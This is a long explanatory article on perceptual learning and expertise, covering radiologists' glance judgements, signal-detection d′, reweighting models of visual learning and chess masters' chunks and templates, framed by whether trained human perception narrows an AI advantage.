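# How far perceptual training gives people new native representations, and whether its limits leave room for AI

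## What is perceptual learning, and what counts as a new native representation?

Perceptual learning is a lasting change, produced by practice or experience, in how a person picks up information from the senses. For example, in *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues (2022) showed chest X-rays, half of them with a lesion, to 16 radiologists and 18 final-year medical students. In the fastest condition, each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, which allowed a single glance but no search. The radiologists, who had each examined more than 10,000 X-rays, told normal from abnormal images well above chance. The students did no better than chance, even though they knew what lungs and lesions are and had seen X-rays in courses and textbooks.

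Practice may have made the radiologists faster and surer with the same vision everyone has, or it may have given them a new way of encoding X-rays that works as directly as the ordinary way of encoding faces. The second, stronger possibility interests writers on AI such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, because designers could in principle give a machine a perceptual system built for any domain, such as computer code, and people may be unable to match that. If practice can build such systems in people, the machine's advantage is smaller than it seems.

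### Perceptual learning apart from facts and procedures

In a 1963 survey article, the psychologist Eleanor Gibson gave the classic definition of perceptual learning as "any relatively permanent and consistent change in the perception of a stimulus array" that follows practice or experience with the array. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* divides this into three conditions and gives an example that fails each one. The change must last, which excludes the illusion in which a person who stares at a waterfall for a minute then sees nearby rocks drift for perhaps half a minute. It must be a change in perception, which excludes a contrarian who stops liking his favourite beer because it has become popular, since the beer may taste the same to him as before. And it must come from practice or experience, which excludes improved vision after laser eye surgery.

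Most of what people learn by looking is not perceptual learning. Someone who glances at a table and sees a cup on it has learned a fact, but their vision works as it did before. Learning a procedure is different from both, and school algebra shows how far a person can get with only facts and procedures. *Perceptual Learning, Cognition, and Expertise* (Kellman and Massey, 2013) describes students midway through a first algebra course who had to solve equations such as x + 4 = 12. They knew that they should get x alone on one side and do the same thing to both sides, and they got about 80% right. But they needed about 28 seconds per problem, while a person with much more experience sees the answer at a glance.

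Kellman and Massey take the delay as a sign that the students have trouble seeing the equation, a part of the skill that ordinary teaching neglects. The delay alone does not prove this, because procedures also speed up with repetition. But it does show that students can have correct knowledge without expert perception. Kellman and Massey divide the gains from perceptual learning into discovery effects, where the learner starts to pick up features or relations not used before, and fluency effects, where the learner picks up the same information faster or with less attention.

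Evidence suggests that perceptual learning changes what experts see, and not only how well they judge it. Psychologists of the 1970s and 1980s tended to think that only judgement improved. That view lost ground in the 1990s, when studies found that learning alters the adult brain's primary sensory areas, the first cortical stops for signals from the eyes, ears and skin, much more than researchers had supposed. Ransom and Goldstone (2024), in *Perceptual Learning*, add two further kinds of evidence. Training can change how the brain processes an image within the first 170 milliseconds after it appears, which leaves little time for deliberation. The gains also often fail to carry over to new contexts, as one would expect if practice had altered the perceptual machinery rather than taught a general strategy.

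### The representations that everyone has

A native representation is an encoding of a domain that the mind uses directly, quickly and without deliberate reasoning. Almost everyone has one for faces. People take in a face as a whole, without inspecting eyes, nose and mouth in turn, and they do it far less efficiently when the face is upside down. An inverted face has all the same features, which suggests that people normally do more than check features.

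Speech in one's own language is the other familiar case. Native English speakers cannot hear spoken English as noise, even if they try, and they are aware of the meaning but not of the stages between sound and meaning.

A representation can be "native" in the sense used here without being inborn. Basic abilities to perceive objects, motion and faces do seem to rest largely on innate or early-maturing mechanisms, but experience shapes what people build on them. Japanese listeners, for instance, have trouble telling apart the English sounds /r/ and /l/. In 1991 Logan, Lively and Pisoni trained six native speakers of Japanese who had lived in the United States for six months to three years, and the six got better at telling the sounds apart. This improvement is perceptual learning, but it doesn't show that they came to hear the contrast as English speakers do, without effort and in the middle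 of a conversation. Much of the dispute about expert skills concerns this kind of gap between real improvement and a native grasp.

Reading shows that practice can produce at least one new native representation, though it takes years and usually starts in childhood. A fluent reader of English sees a word as one unit, but sees a short string of letters that spells nothing as a string of letters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Nobody is born with this ability, and the human brain did not evolve for print. We need separate evidence to tell whether chess, X-rays or equations can become native in the same way, and whether they can for adults.

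### Intuition as recognition

Experts tend to call their quick judgements intuition. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), the psychologist Herbert Simon wrote that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." He imagined a gifted cook who promptly tells her friends how long a dish should stay in the oven, then says that she has no systematic rules and just uses her intuition. On Simon's account, something in the situation serves as a cue that gives her access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. He compared this to recognising a friend, which people do without knowing which features they relied on.

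Simon thought that if-then rules could account for the whole process. When a doctor notices symptoms that match the "if" part of a stored rule, the rule brings up a diagnosis. *Unpacking Intuition*, a paper in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, builds on a similar idea and proposes that if intuition is a kind of recognition memory, like memory for faces, simulated experience should be able to train it. Its subtitle rightly calls this a conjecture.

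Recognition explains how the answer comes to mind, but not how the expert perceives the scene. Simon's cook may see the dish as her friends do and remember more about such dishes, in which case she has intuition but no new native representation. The radiologists' case is more suggestive of a new representation because their advantage appeared when they had time for only one glance.

### Fodor's mental modules

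A mental module is a specialised, fast and largely automatic mental mechanism for one kind of input. The idea became prominent through the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) listed nine marks of such a mechanism. They hold by degree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains, a system counts as modular if it has most of the marks to an appreciable extent, and some marks weigh more than others. Five of them matter most for trained perception:

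- Speed. Fodor's examples take half a second or less. People who repeat speech while they listen to it lag behind the speaker by only about 250 milliseconds.
- Automatic operation. The mechanism starts whenever its kind of input appears, and it runs to the end whether or not the person wants it to.
- Restriction to one domain, such as faces, colour or the grammar of sentences.
- Closure to other knowledge, which Fodor called informational encapsulation and regarded as more or less essential. In the Müller-Lyer illusion two equal lines look unequal because their arrowheads point in different directions, and they go on looking unequal after the viewer has measured them.
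- Dedicated brain tissue.

Another of Fodor's nine marks of a mental module rules out trained modules by definition. He held that modules develop on an inborn schedule, which the environment triggers but does not teach. No chess player's skill could meet that condition. Later theorists relaxed the list. Peter Carruthers, who argues that the whole mind is modular, gave up innateness, speed and even closure in Fodor's strict sense. On a definition that loose, a trained module is easier to find, but finding one is less of a discovery. The interesting case is a learned skill that has the other main marks.

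The Müller-Lyer illusion shows why such a skill is at least conceivable. How strongly people see the illusion varies with upbringing. Adults in Western cultures see it strongly, while hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari Desert are nearly immune. So vision can ignore what a person knows and still be shaped by what they have seen over many years. But the philosopher Robert McCauley and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who drew attention to this variation, warned that the findings point to a critical stage in childhood and are not evidence that adult vision can change in the same way.

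### Four checks for an expert skill

Whether perception is closed to other knowledge is hard to test in experts, because people's reports mix what they see with what they judge. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of the target's distance than people who had thrown a light one. The effect vanished in a follow-up that told participants to go by visual appearance alone. Four other questions are easier to test in chess players, radiologists, pilots and algebra students.

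1. Is the skill fast and undemanding? Half a second is a reasonable limit, going by Fodor's examples. Kellman and Massey add a condition about attention: automatic pickup should suffer little or not at all when the person has other things to attend to. Speed alone proves little. Most adults know at once that 7 × 8 is 56, and what they have there is a well-rehearsed fact.

2. Does it use units that novices lack? In Kellman and Massey's comparison, novices pick up simple features, while experts pick up relations and larger chunks, meaning familiar patterns that they recognise as one unit. Experimenters can test for chunks by scattering the elements at random, pieces on a chessboard for example, so that the elements remain and the patterns go. An expert who depends on the patterns should then lose much of the advantage. Turning the image upside down is a rougher test of the same kind. It hurt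 the radiologists' accuracy, though Bilalić and colleagues concede that inversion may reveal no more than a sensitivity to orientation.

3. Does it work on new cases? A child who has met several dogs can recognise a dog that he or she has never seen, and a memory for particular dogs would not be enough for that. Read literally, Gibson's definition covers only the displays a person has practised on. Her own examples, which include chick sexing and X-ray reading, extend to similar new ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perceptual Learning* point out.

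4. Does it have its own neural basis? Any lasting skill must change the brain somewhere, so a scan that merely shows a difference between experts and novices settles little. Fodor's standard is stricter and calls for circuitry in a limited area that serves this one function. Even face perception may fall short of it, because the brain region best known for responding to faces also responds to birds and cars.

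Ransom and Goldstone count a lack of transfer, meaning no improvement on tasks or materials the person did not practise, among the signs that training has changed perception. A skill might therefore fail a test on new cases precisely because it is perceptual, so the new cases should be of the same kind as the practised ones. A radiologist has to read the next patient's X-ray, but should not be expected to have a better eye for street scenes. According to the studies that Bilalić and colleagues review, radiologists do no better than other people on images of everyday scenes or objects.

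The four answers bear on two different claims. There is good reason to call a skill a native representation if it is fast, relies on new units and extends to new cases, wherever in the brain it is located. Evidence that the skill has its own neural basis matters for the stronger claim that practice has built a mental module.

### Measuring discrimination with d′

Experiments on these questions need to measure how well a person tells two kinds of image apart. The percentage of correct answers is a poor measure because it depends partly on how readily the person calls an image abnormal. Someone who calls every X-ray abnormal will catch every lesion without having learned anything.

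The usual remedy is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which combines two rates. The hit rate is the share of abnormal images that the person calls abnormal. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal images that the person also calls abnormal. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It gives the point that has that proportion of the curve to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A person who says "abnormal" equally often to both kinds of image has a d′ of 0, whatever the actual rates.

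A worked example comes from Carrigan, Curby and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*. They showed chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds to 26 radiologists, six of them still in training, and asked whether each image contained a nodule, a small rounded spot that can be a sign of cancer. Half of the images did. The radiologists' hit rate was 64%, and they were right on 63% of all images. With equal numbers of both kinds of image, they must have been right on about 62% of the normal ones, which makes the false-alarm rate about 38%. Since z(0.64) is 0.36 and z(0.38) is −0.31,

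d′ = 0.36 − (−0.31) ≈ 0.67

A radiologist who is readier to say yes might have 84% hits and 63% false alarms. This radiologist would catch many more nodules, raise many more false alarms and get a slightly lower share of answers right, about 60%. The d′ would still be about 0.66, because the ability to tell the images apart is the same and only the readiness to say yes has changed.

Carrigan and colleagues report a mean d′ of 0.74 for the radiologists. They calculated d′ for each radiologist and then averaged the results, which need not give the same value as calculating d′ from averaged rates. Their 26 comparison participants, who had no experience with X-rays, reached 0.26. Both figures are probably a little high, since everyone had already seen the images in earlier parts of the experiment. A person with no bias towards either answer gets about 69% right at a d′ of 1 and about 84% right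 at a d′ of 2. Radiologists with unlimited viewing time reach a d′ of roughly 1.0 to 2.5.

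## What changes in a person who practises seeing?

Practice can raise a person's d′ by teaching them which features to attend to, how to tell apart things that used to look the same, or how to take in several parts as one unit. It can also make the judgement quicker and less tiring without changing its accuracy. Goldstone (1998), a review also titled *Perceptual Learning*, covers most of the standard experiments on these changes.

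### Attention weighting and differentiation

Attention weighting means attending more to the features that matter for a task and less to the others. Goldstone tested it in 1994 by teaching people to sort squares into two categories. The category depended on one property, such as size, and another, such as brightness, was irrelevant. He then asked them whether two squares were physically identical. They had become better at noticing differences in the property that had mattered, most of all near the boundary between the categories. Knowing the categories did not help with this task, so the sorting practice had probably changed how well people told the squares apart, not only how they labelled them.

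Exposure to a stimulus is often not enough to improve how well people perceive it. In 1992 Shiu and Pashler had observers practise telling apart two lines that differed in tilt by 3°. The observers improved whether or not they received feedback. When observers attended to the lines' brightness instead, they got no better at judging tilt. But people sometimes do learn from stimuli that are irrelevant to their task, and Ransom and Goldstone count this as a recognised variety of perceptual learning.

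In differentiation, things that once looked the same come to look different. In 1955 James and Eleanor Gibson found that people who practised identifying scribbles got better at telling them apart, even without feedback. An extreme case is the vernier task, in which the observer says whether one line sits slightly above or below another. Trained observers can detect offsets smaller than the spacing between the light-sensitive cells of the eye. They can do this because neighbouring cells respond to overlapping regions, so a tiny shift changes the balance of activity among several of them. This information was available before training, but the observers had not been using it.

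Some apparent differentiation may have a simpler explanation. Chick sexing, the sorting of day-old chickens into male and female, is often cited as a skill that takes long practice. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) gave inexperienced college students a short page of instructions on how the sexes differ in shape, and the students then sorted photographs of chicks nearly as well as experts. Goldstone leaves open whether such instructions can change perception itself. Perhaps the students could already see the relevant shape and only needed to hear which sex it went with. If so, part of the experts' advantage was a fact that someone could have told them. The study measured accuracy on photographs, though, not the speed that the job demands.

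### Unitisation and automaticity

Unitisation fuses several parts into one unit, so that a person who used to check each part now detects the whole. Shiffrin and Lightfoot (1997) studied it with a search task in which participants looked for a target shape among distractors and needed three line segments to tell them apart. If people check the segments one by one, each added distractor makes the search much longer. Over 20 sessions, the extra time per distractor fell sharply, and Goldstone reports fivefold improvements in response times. Shiffrin and Lightfoot concluded that the separate segments had become a unit.

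People can't fuse just any features. In a similar search for combinations of colour and shape, Treisman and Gelade (1980) found that the time each distractor added hardly changed over 1,664 trials. Logan (1994) found that practice didn't reduce the time each distractor added when people searched for a dash above a plus sign, unless the dash and the plus were connected. The parts of a chessboard or an X-ray are spatially related, which gives learners more to work with than an arbitrary pairing of colour and shape. Even so, these failures are a reason not to assume that enough practice will make a unit out of anything.

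The last change is automaticity, which means picking up information with little or no attention. In Shiffrin and Schneider's (1977) experiments, a letter that had consistently been the target in a detection task still captured participants' attention when it later became a distractor they were supposed to ignore. This effect is unlikely to be a strategy, because it persists even though it hurts performance. It also resembles the automatic operation on Fodor's list of marks. Conversely, people respond more slowly to targets that used to be distractors than to items they have never seen, and this slowing can last more than two weeks.

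### The telegraph operators' plateaus

Attention weighting, differentiation and unitisation mostly produce discovery effects, while automaticity is a fluency effect. Kellman and Massey concede that the line between the two is not always clear. Learning to ignore irrelevant features is a discovery effect, but it also makes a person faster because there is less to process.

The two kinds of effect may also reinforce each other. In 1899 William Bryan and Noble Harter described telegraph operators learning to receive Morse code. The operators' speed rose, stayed level for a long time, and then rose substantially again with further practice. Bryan and Harter thought the operators had kept improving during the level stretch by picking up the same information with less and less effort, which the speed scores did not show. In their view, this eventually left the operators enough attention to find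 larger patterns in the clicks, which made them faster.

Kellman and Massey suggest that this cycle of discovery, fluency and further discovery may drive the highest achievements in many fields. It would explain why expertise takes so long, because learners have to become fluent with each level of pattern before they can discover the next. Plateaus alone are not enough to support the theory, since progress can also stall and resume when a learner's motivation or method changes. A direct test would have to measure whether spare attention grows during a plateau, before performance rises again.

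### New detectors or a better reading of old ones

Practice might improve the brain's detectors, the cells that respond to particular features of an image, or it might change how much each detector contributes to a decision. Similarly, a sound engineer can get a clearer recording with better microphones or by adjusting the mixing desk. Better detectors would give the learner a new representation in the most literal sense, while changing their contributions would help the brain use an existing one better.

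Petrov, Dosher and Lu (2005), in *The Dynamics of Perceptual Learning*, put the second possibility into a computer model. The model takes in the same grey-scale images as human observers and decides whether a striped patch leans left or right. Its first stage has 35 detectors, which cover seven orientations and five stripe widths and resemble cells in the primary visual cortex. Training never changes these detectors. A single decision unit adds up their activity:

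u = Σ wᵢaᵢ − b

Here aᵢ is the activity of detector i, wᵢ is the weight the decision unit gives it, and b is a bias that offsets a tendency to give one answer too often. The answer is "right" if u is positive and "left" if it is negative. The full model also adds random noise to u, because people do not always give the same answer to the same image.

After each trial the correct answer changes the weights. The basic change for detector i is

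δᵢ = η aᵢ F

where η is the learning rate and F is +0.5 when the correct answer was "right" and −0.5 when it was "left". The model multiplies an upward change by (1 − wᵢ) and a downward change by (wᵢ + 1), which keeps all weights between −1 and 1.

An example with two detectors shows how this works. One is tuned to left-leaning stripes and the other to right-leaning stripes. A left-leaning image produces activities of 0.6 and 0.2, and a right-leaning image produces 0.2 and 0.6. Both weights start at 0.10, b is 0, and there is no noise. The learning rate is 1 so that a few trials have a visible effect, whereas Petrov and colleagues used about 0.0015 over thousands of trials. Initially, u is 0.08 for both images, so the answer is always "right".

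| Trial | Correct answer | u | Answer given | Left detector's new weight | Right detector's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.08 | right | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 2 | left | 0.19 | right | −0.17 | 0.23 |
| 3 | right | 0.10 | right | −0.05 | 0.46 |
| 4 | left | 0.06 | right | −0.34 | 0.31 |

On trial 2, for instance, the left detector's basic change is 1 × 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.30. Multiplying this by 0.19 + 1 gives −0.36, which lowers the weight from 0.19 to −0.17. After trial 4, a left-leaning image gives u = (−0.34 × 0.6) + (0.31 × 0.2) = −0.14, and a right-leaning image gives u = 0.12. Both answers are now correct, but the detectors still respond to each image as they did before the first trial.

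A third detector, tuned to vertical stripes, would respond equally to both images, so its weight would go up on some trials and down on others and stay near 0, however active it was. In the full simulation, the target stripes leaned by only 10°, but the largest weights went to detectors tuned 30° from vertical, even though those tuned to 15° matched the stripes better. A detector's weight depends on how reliably its activity differs between the two answers, and the detector that best matches the stripes may not be the one whose activity differs most reliably.

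Petrov and colleagues compared the model with 13 people who each did 9,600 trials over eight days. A striped patch appeared for 75 milliseconds in a field of textured visual noise, and the texture leaned left in some blocks of trials and right in others. People's sensitivity (d′) rose with practice, but it dropped every time the texture changed and then recovered. The drops equalled about 40% of the total gain from learning and were as large at the fifth change as at the first. The model showed the same drops, because the best weights differ between the two textures and the model has to use one set for both. With six fitted parameters, it accounted for 88% of the variance in the d′ scores. Sharper detectors for the patch would not obviously produce such drops, since the patch was the same throughout.

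Petrov and colleagues rightly describe their result as an existence proof. Reweighting is enough to explain learning in this task, and the task suits reweighting well because a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs is close to the best possible way to do it.

### When people need new features

No weighted sum can solve certain other tasks. Suppose a learner must answer "yes" to images with both of two features or neither, and "no" to images with only one. Let each detector's activity be 1 if its feature is present and 0 otherwise. Answering "yes" to images with neither feature requires u = −b to be positive, so b must be negative. Answering "no" to images with one feature requires w₁ < b and w₂ < b, so w₁ + w₂ must be less than 2b, which is less than b because b is negative. But answering "yes" to images with both features requires w₁ + w₂ > b, so no weights meet all these conditions. The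 learner needs a further unit that responds to the combination of features, and with that unit the task is easy.

Neural networks with a layer of units between input and output can build such combinations. Some of the networks that Goldstone reviews were trained only on photographs of natural scenes, without feedback, and developed detectors for oriented line segments much like those in the visual cortex. Networks also given feedback about categories developed features suited to those categories. According to Goldstone, this ability is useful because a small fixed set of features will sooner or later fail to distinguish two things that matter, while a set large enough for every possible need would consist mostly of features that nobody uses.

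There is evidence that people build features too. Schyns and Rodet (1997) taught participants categories defined by unfamiliar curved shapes. When a later category contained two such shapes side by side, participants who had already learned one of them as a defining part were more likely to see the pair as two components, while others were more likely to treat it as a single whole. Experience had therefore changed the features they used to describe new objects. This is closer to a new representation than anything in the stripes task, although descriptions can change while the detectors at the first stage of vision stay the same.

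The two accounts are partly compatible. If practice changes the weights on the connections into a middle layer, the units in that layer come to respond to different patterns, and later stages can use them as new features. The same change is then both a better reading of the detectors below and a new representation for the stages above. The remaining dispute is mainly about which level practice changes.

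Recordings from single cells in monkeys mostly favour a change at a late stage of processing. Schoups, Vogels and colleagues (2001), in *Practising orientation identification improves orientation coding in V1 neurons*, did find sharper responses in the primary visual cortex, in cells tuned some way off the practised orientation, where the stripes model put its largest weights. Another group failed to replicate the finding the following year, and Petrov and colleagues argue that such changes are in any case too small to explain how much the animals improved. According to *Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity*, when monkeys learned to judge the direction of motion, their improvement was accompanied by changes in an area that helps turn motion signals into decisions, but not by matching changes in the area that represents the motion.

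### Learning that stays in one place

For a long time the best argument that practice changes the earliest detectors was that laboratory learning often fails to transfer. Karni and Sagi (1991), in *Where practice makes perfect in texture discrimination*, trained people to pick out a small patch of lines from a background of lines at another angle. The improvement was confined to the trained part of the visual field and depended on the orientation of the background lines, though not of the target lines. Little of it carried over from the trained eye to the other. The primary visual cortex is the only part of the cortex that keeps the two eyes' signals apart, so Karni and Sagi concluded that the learning probably took place there.

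Petrov and colleagues object that a change in weights would be just as specific, because lines in a new place or at a new angle activate different detectors, whose weights practice has not adjusted. A better test keeps the detectors the same and changes the task. In one such study, people's vernier judgements improved by 65%, while their orientation judgements, which should rely on the same detectors, improved by less than 10%. If practice had sharpened the detectors, both kinds of judgement should have improved.

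Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2008) raised a further problem for the early-detector view in *Complete Transfer of Perceptual Learning across Retinal Locations Enabled by Double Training*. People practised one task, such as judging contrast, in one part of the visual field, and a different task, such as judging orientation, in a second part. Their improvement on the contrast task then transferred completely to the second part, where they had not practised it. Neither a change in detectors that serve only the first part nor a change in the weights on those detectors alone could have had this effect. People must have learned something about contrast that was not tied to a location, and practising the unrelated task somehow made it usable in the second part.

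Double training can transfer learning from one sense to another. In *A supramodal and conceptual representation of subsecond time revealed with perceptual learning*, eight participants alternated blocks of judging brief time intervals by ear with blocks of a visual contrast task. Their visual judgements of the same intervals improved by 0.26 log units, which was not significantly different from the 0.20 gained through direct visual practice. Practice by ear alone had improved visual judgements only about 60% as much as direct practice. The group was small, but the gain was consistent across participants.

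In other designs, learning has stayed specific to the trained places. Le Dantec and Seitz (2012), in *High Resolution, High Capacity, Spatial Specificity in Perceptual Learning*, trained people to find targets at 24 places in the visual field and then tested them at 12 untrained places nearby. Performance was significantly better at the trained places. This shows that practice at many places isn't enough to make a skill general, and that a good deal of what people learn in these tasks is local. The result is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' findings, because the 12 places had received no training of any kind.

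### Which account is ahead

By 2025 the main models all used reweighting. The review *How perceptual learning rewires brain connectivity* discusses several influential models, which differ in how much they attribute to feedback from higher brain areas, and classes them all as reweighting models. The term has broadened to cover changes in the connections from any lower visual stage to any higher one, so it allows for new features at the higher stages. It therefore rules out much less than the 2005 model, which had fixed detectors and a single decision unit.

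More recent evidence suggests that detectors are not completely fixed. *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback* reports that learning robustly raised the firing rates of cells in V4, an intermediate stage of visual processing. The proposed explanation is that training improves the higher areas that make the decision, which then send back signals that strengthen task-relevant activity in the visual cortex. On this view, a representation and the way the brain reads it may be "functionally intertwined". Still, a higher firing rate in existing cells is a modest change, well short of a new kind of detector.

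For simple laboratory tasks, the evidence better supports the view that practice changes later stages of visual processing and leaves the first stage largely as it was. Training could still produce native representations at those later stages, such as a fluent reader's units for words, and any new representation of chess positions or X-rays would have to be found there.

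## What do chess masters see, and how much of their strength is it?

Chess suits the study of trained perception because players have Elo ratings, which measure their strength from their wins and losses and their opponents' ratings. By a common classification, Class A players are rated between 1800 and 2000, Experts between 2000 and 2200, and Masters above 2200, while grandmasters are usually above 2500. Researchers can therefore check whether an ability grows with strength. The ability they have studied most is memory for chess positions. This work goes back to the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who published his main book on chess thinking in 1946.

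De Groot asked players ranging from grandmasters to ordinary club players to think aloud while they chose a move. According to *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks*, he found that grandmasters considered about as many moves as weaker players but focused on good ones much earlier. He had at first supposed that the best players could plan longer sequences of moves. He judged that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

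In another task, de Groot showed players a position from a game for a few seconds, took it away and asked them to rebuild it from memory. The strongest players were almost perfect, and weaker players did far worse. He concluded that a key part of chess skill was perception, which years of practice had trained to give quick access to knowledge.

### Chunks

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon explained the masters' memory with chunks, which are familiar patterns of pieces. One common chunk has a white king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a knight on f3 (the letter gives the column and the number gives the row, counted from White's side). A beginner has to remember five pieces on five squares, while a master remembers one pattern. On this theory everyone's short-term memory holds only a few items, but each of the master's items points to a pattern of several pieces in long-term memory.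 The same patterns also bring plausible moves to mind.

Chase and Simon identified chunks by timing players as they rebuilt positions. They used de Groot's recall task and a task in which players copied a position from another board. When a player placed two pieces less than two seconds apart, the pieces were usually related in several ways. For example, one defended the other, or they stood close together and had the same colour. Pieces placed on either side of a longer pause had far fewer relations, so Chase and Simon treated these pauses as boundaries between chunks.

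In this study, Chase and Simon tested only one Master, one Expert and one Class A player, and the Master was out of practice, as Gobet and Simon (1998) acknowledge in *Expert Chess Memory*. The players also used real pieces, so the number that fits in one hand may have limited the size of the apparent chunks. But other methods also point to chunks. Frey and Adesman (1976) built up positions on six slides, adding about four pieces each time and showing each slide for two seconds. Players remembered more when the added pieces formed a chunk than when they formed a column of the board, or when the whole position was visible for the full 12 seconds. In a study by Freyhoff, Gruber and Ziegler (1992), players divided positions into groups that seemed natural to them. Masters' groups averaged 3.6 pieces and weaker players' groups averaged 2.7, roughly the size of the chunks that Chase and Simon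 had found by timing.

Masters rarely mention these groups when they describe a position. They talk about the type of opening or the main plan. De Groot and the psychologist Fernand Gobet, a strong player rated about 2400, suggested that the groups may be too obvious for masters to notice, or that masters have no words for them. That would resemble the way people hear speech in their own language. But masters would also fail to mention the groups if the groups played no part in their thinking, so the evidence has to come from the timing and grouping experiments.

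### Templates

Chase and Simon's theory had two weaknesses. If masters held a position only in short-term memory, a distracting task between viewing and recall should erase most of it, but such tasks reduce their recall only slightly. The chunks were also too small. The largest seldom had more than four or five pieces, so three of them would cover at most 15 of the 25 pieces in a typical middlegame position, and masters recall many more.

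Gobet and Simon's solution was the template, a large chunk with a fixed core and open slots that the player can fill quickly. One template that their computer program learned has 13 pieces in its core. Its slots can record, for instance, that the white king is on g1 and a white rook on e1. With five slots filled, the template holds 18 pieces but still takes up only one place in short-term memory. Players develop templates from patterns they meet often, mostly positions 10 or 15 moves into familiar openings. Since the slots are part of long-term memory, a distracting task does not erase their contents.

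Gobet and Simon found evidence for units of this size when they repeated the 1973 experiment with a computer display and a mouse, which removed the limit on how many pieces a player's hand could hold. The largest chunk that masters placed now averaged up to 17 pieces.

### How CHREST takes in a board

Gobet and Simon, in *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, describe the program, which they call CHREST. It simulates how a player looks at a position and remembers it:

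1. CHREST fixates one square, which stands for a single glance. It takes in the pieces on that square and on all squares up to two squares away, so at most 25 of the board's 64 squares.

2. It sorts these pieces through a discrimination net, which works like the branching keys that botanists use to identify plants. At each branch the program tests which piece comes next and where it stands. The pieces move down the branches until they reach a stored pattern, the chunk that CHREST then recognises.

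3. It puts a pointer to the chunk into short-term memory, which takes 0.05 seconds. This memory has room for three chunks. A new chunk pushes out the oldest one, except that the largest chunk so far stays until a larger one replaces it. If a template is already in short-term memory, CHREST can instead put the new chunk into one of the template's slots, which takes 0.25 seconds.

4. It chooses the next square to fixate. The largest chunk found so far can suggest where to look. If it has no suggestion, CHREST looks at a conspicuous piece, follows a line of attack or defence, goes to a part of the board it has not yet visited, or picks a square at random.

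5. If time allows, it learns. Adding a new chunk to the net takes 8 seconds, and adding information to an existing chunk takes 2 seconds.

These times explain why preparation matters so much in the recall task. Five seconds is too short to learn even one new chunk, but long enough for about 20 glances and for filling several slots. A player who already has suitable chunks and templates can therefore store most of the board, while a player without them can store little. Gobet and Simon took the learning times from earlier models of how people learn verbal material rather than fitting them to chess players, which makes the model harder to adjust after the fact. Some other settings were arbitrary, such as the number of similar chunks that must accumulate before CHREST creates a slot.

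### Recall after one to sixty seconds

To test the model, Gobet and Simon showed positions to 20 players for nine different times, from 1 to 60 seconds. Five were Masters, eight were Experts and seven were Class A players. The positions came from little-known games between masters, so the players could not simply have remembered the games, and had about 25 pieces on average. A curve described the results for each group:

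P = 100 − Be^(−c(t − 1))

P is the percentage of pieces that a player puts back correctly, and t is the viewing time in seconds. At one second the exponential term equals 1, which makes P equal to 100 − B. So B is the percentage of pieces still missing after one second, and c determines how quickly the player picks up the rest. Masters had B = 29.24 and c = 0.435, and Class A players had B = 75.18 and c = 0.033. At five seconds this gives

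Masters: P = 100 − 29.24 × e^(−1.74) = 100 − 29.24 × 0.176 ≈ 95

Class A players: P = 100 − 75.18 × e^(−0.132) = 100 − 75.18 × 0.876 ≈ 34

On a board of 25 pieces, that is about 24 pieces compared with eight or nine. The values of c mean that with each further second the Masters pick up about 35% of the pieces they are still missing, and the Class A players about 3%.

The curve fits the Masters worst, explaining 35% of the variation in their scores compared with 66% for Class A players. It predicts 99% for the Masters at ten seconds, but they averaged 92.4% because two of the five reached only about 85%. The figure of 95% at five seconds is therefore probably a few points too high. This hardly affects the comparison, because the groups differ by about 60 points.

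Gobet and Simon also tested the players on boards with the same kinds of pieces on random squares. The fitted curves give these percentages of correct pieces:

| Players | Game position, 1 s | Game position, 5 s | Random position, 5 s | Random position, 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 71% | 95% | 25% | 72% |
| Experts | 34% | 51% | 19% | 58% |
| Class A | 25% | 34% | 12% | 36% |

After seeing a game position for one second, long enough for about four glances, Masters remembered as much of it as Class A players did after 30 seconds. Their advantage came from the size of their chunks. At exposures of up to ten seconds, Masters, Experts and Class A players did not differ reliably in how many chunks they placed. Most averages were between two and five, which agrees with other evidence that visual short-term memory holds three or four chunks. But after one second, the largest chunk had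 four or five pieces for Class A players and nine or ten for Experts. The Masters' largest chunk averaged 14 to 15 pieces over all their viewing times.

CHREST reproduced most of these results. Gobet and Simon trained it on several thousand positions from masters' games and stopped at three sizes of net, 500, 10,000 and 300,000 chunks, which roughly matched the three groups' recall after five seconds. Agreement at five seconds was therefore built in, so only the other times tested the program. It fit the results well for Class A players and Experts, but it recalled somewhat less than the Masters. When Gobet and Simon switched off the template slots, the largest net's recall stayed at about 64% between two and ten seconds, compared with 84% with the slots on.

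So the Masters must have had something larger than ordinary chunks, though not necessarily templates exactly as CHREST implements them. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed in 1995 that strong players have a single memory structure with a place for each of the 64 squares. Gobet and Simon object that such a structure would store any piece on any square, so masters should recall random positions far better than they do.

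### Random and mirrored boards

Masters lose most of their advantage when the pieces are placed on random squares, as we would expect if they depend on familiar patterns. With five seconds to view the board, the gap between Masters and Class A players shrinks from about 61 points to about 14. Better general memory can't explain the masters' advantage, because it would help with random boards as well.

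The remaining 14 points are compatible with the chunking theory, although it once seemed to rule out any advantage for masters on random boards. Pieces on random squares sometimes form a familiar group of two or three by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will recognise such groups more often. In CHREST, too, the larger nets recalled random positions slightly better than the smaller ones.

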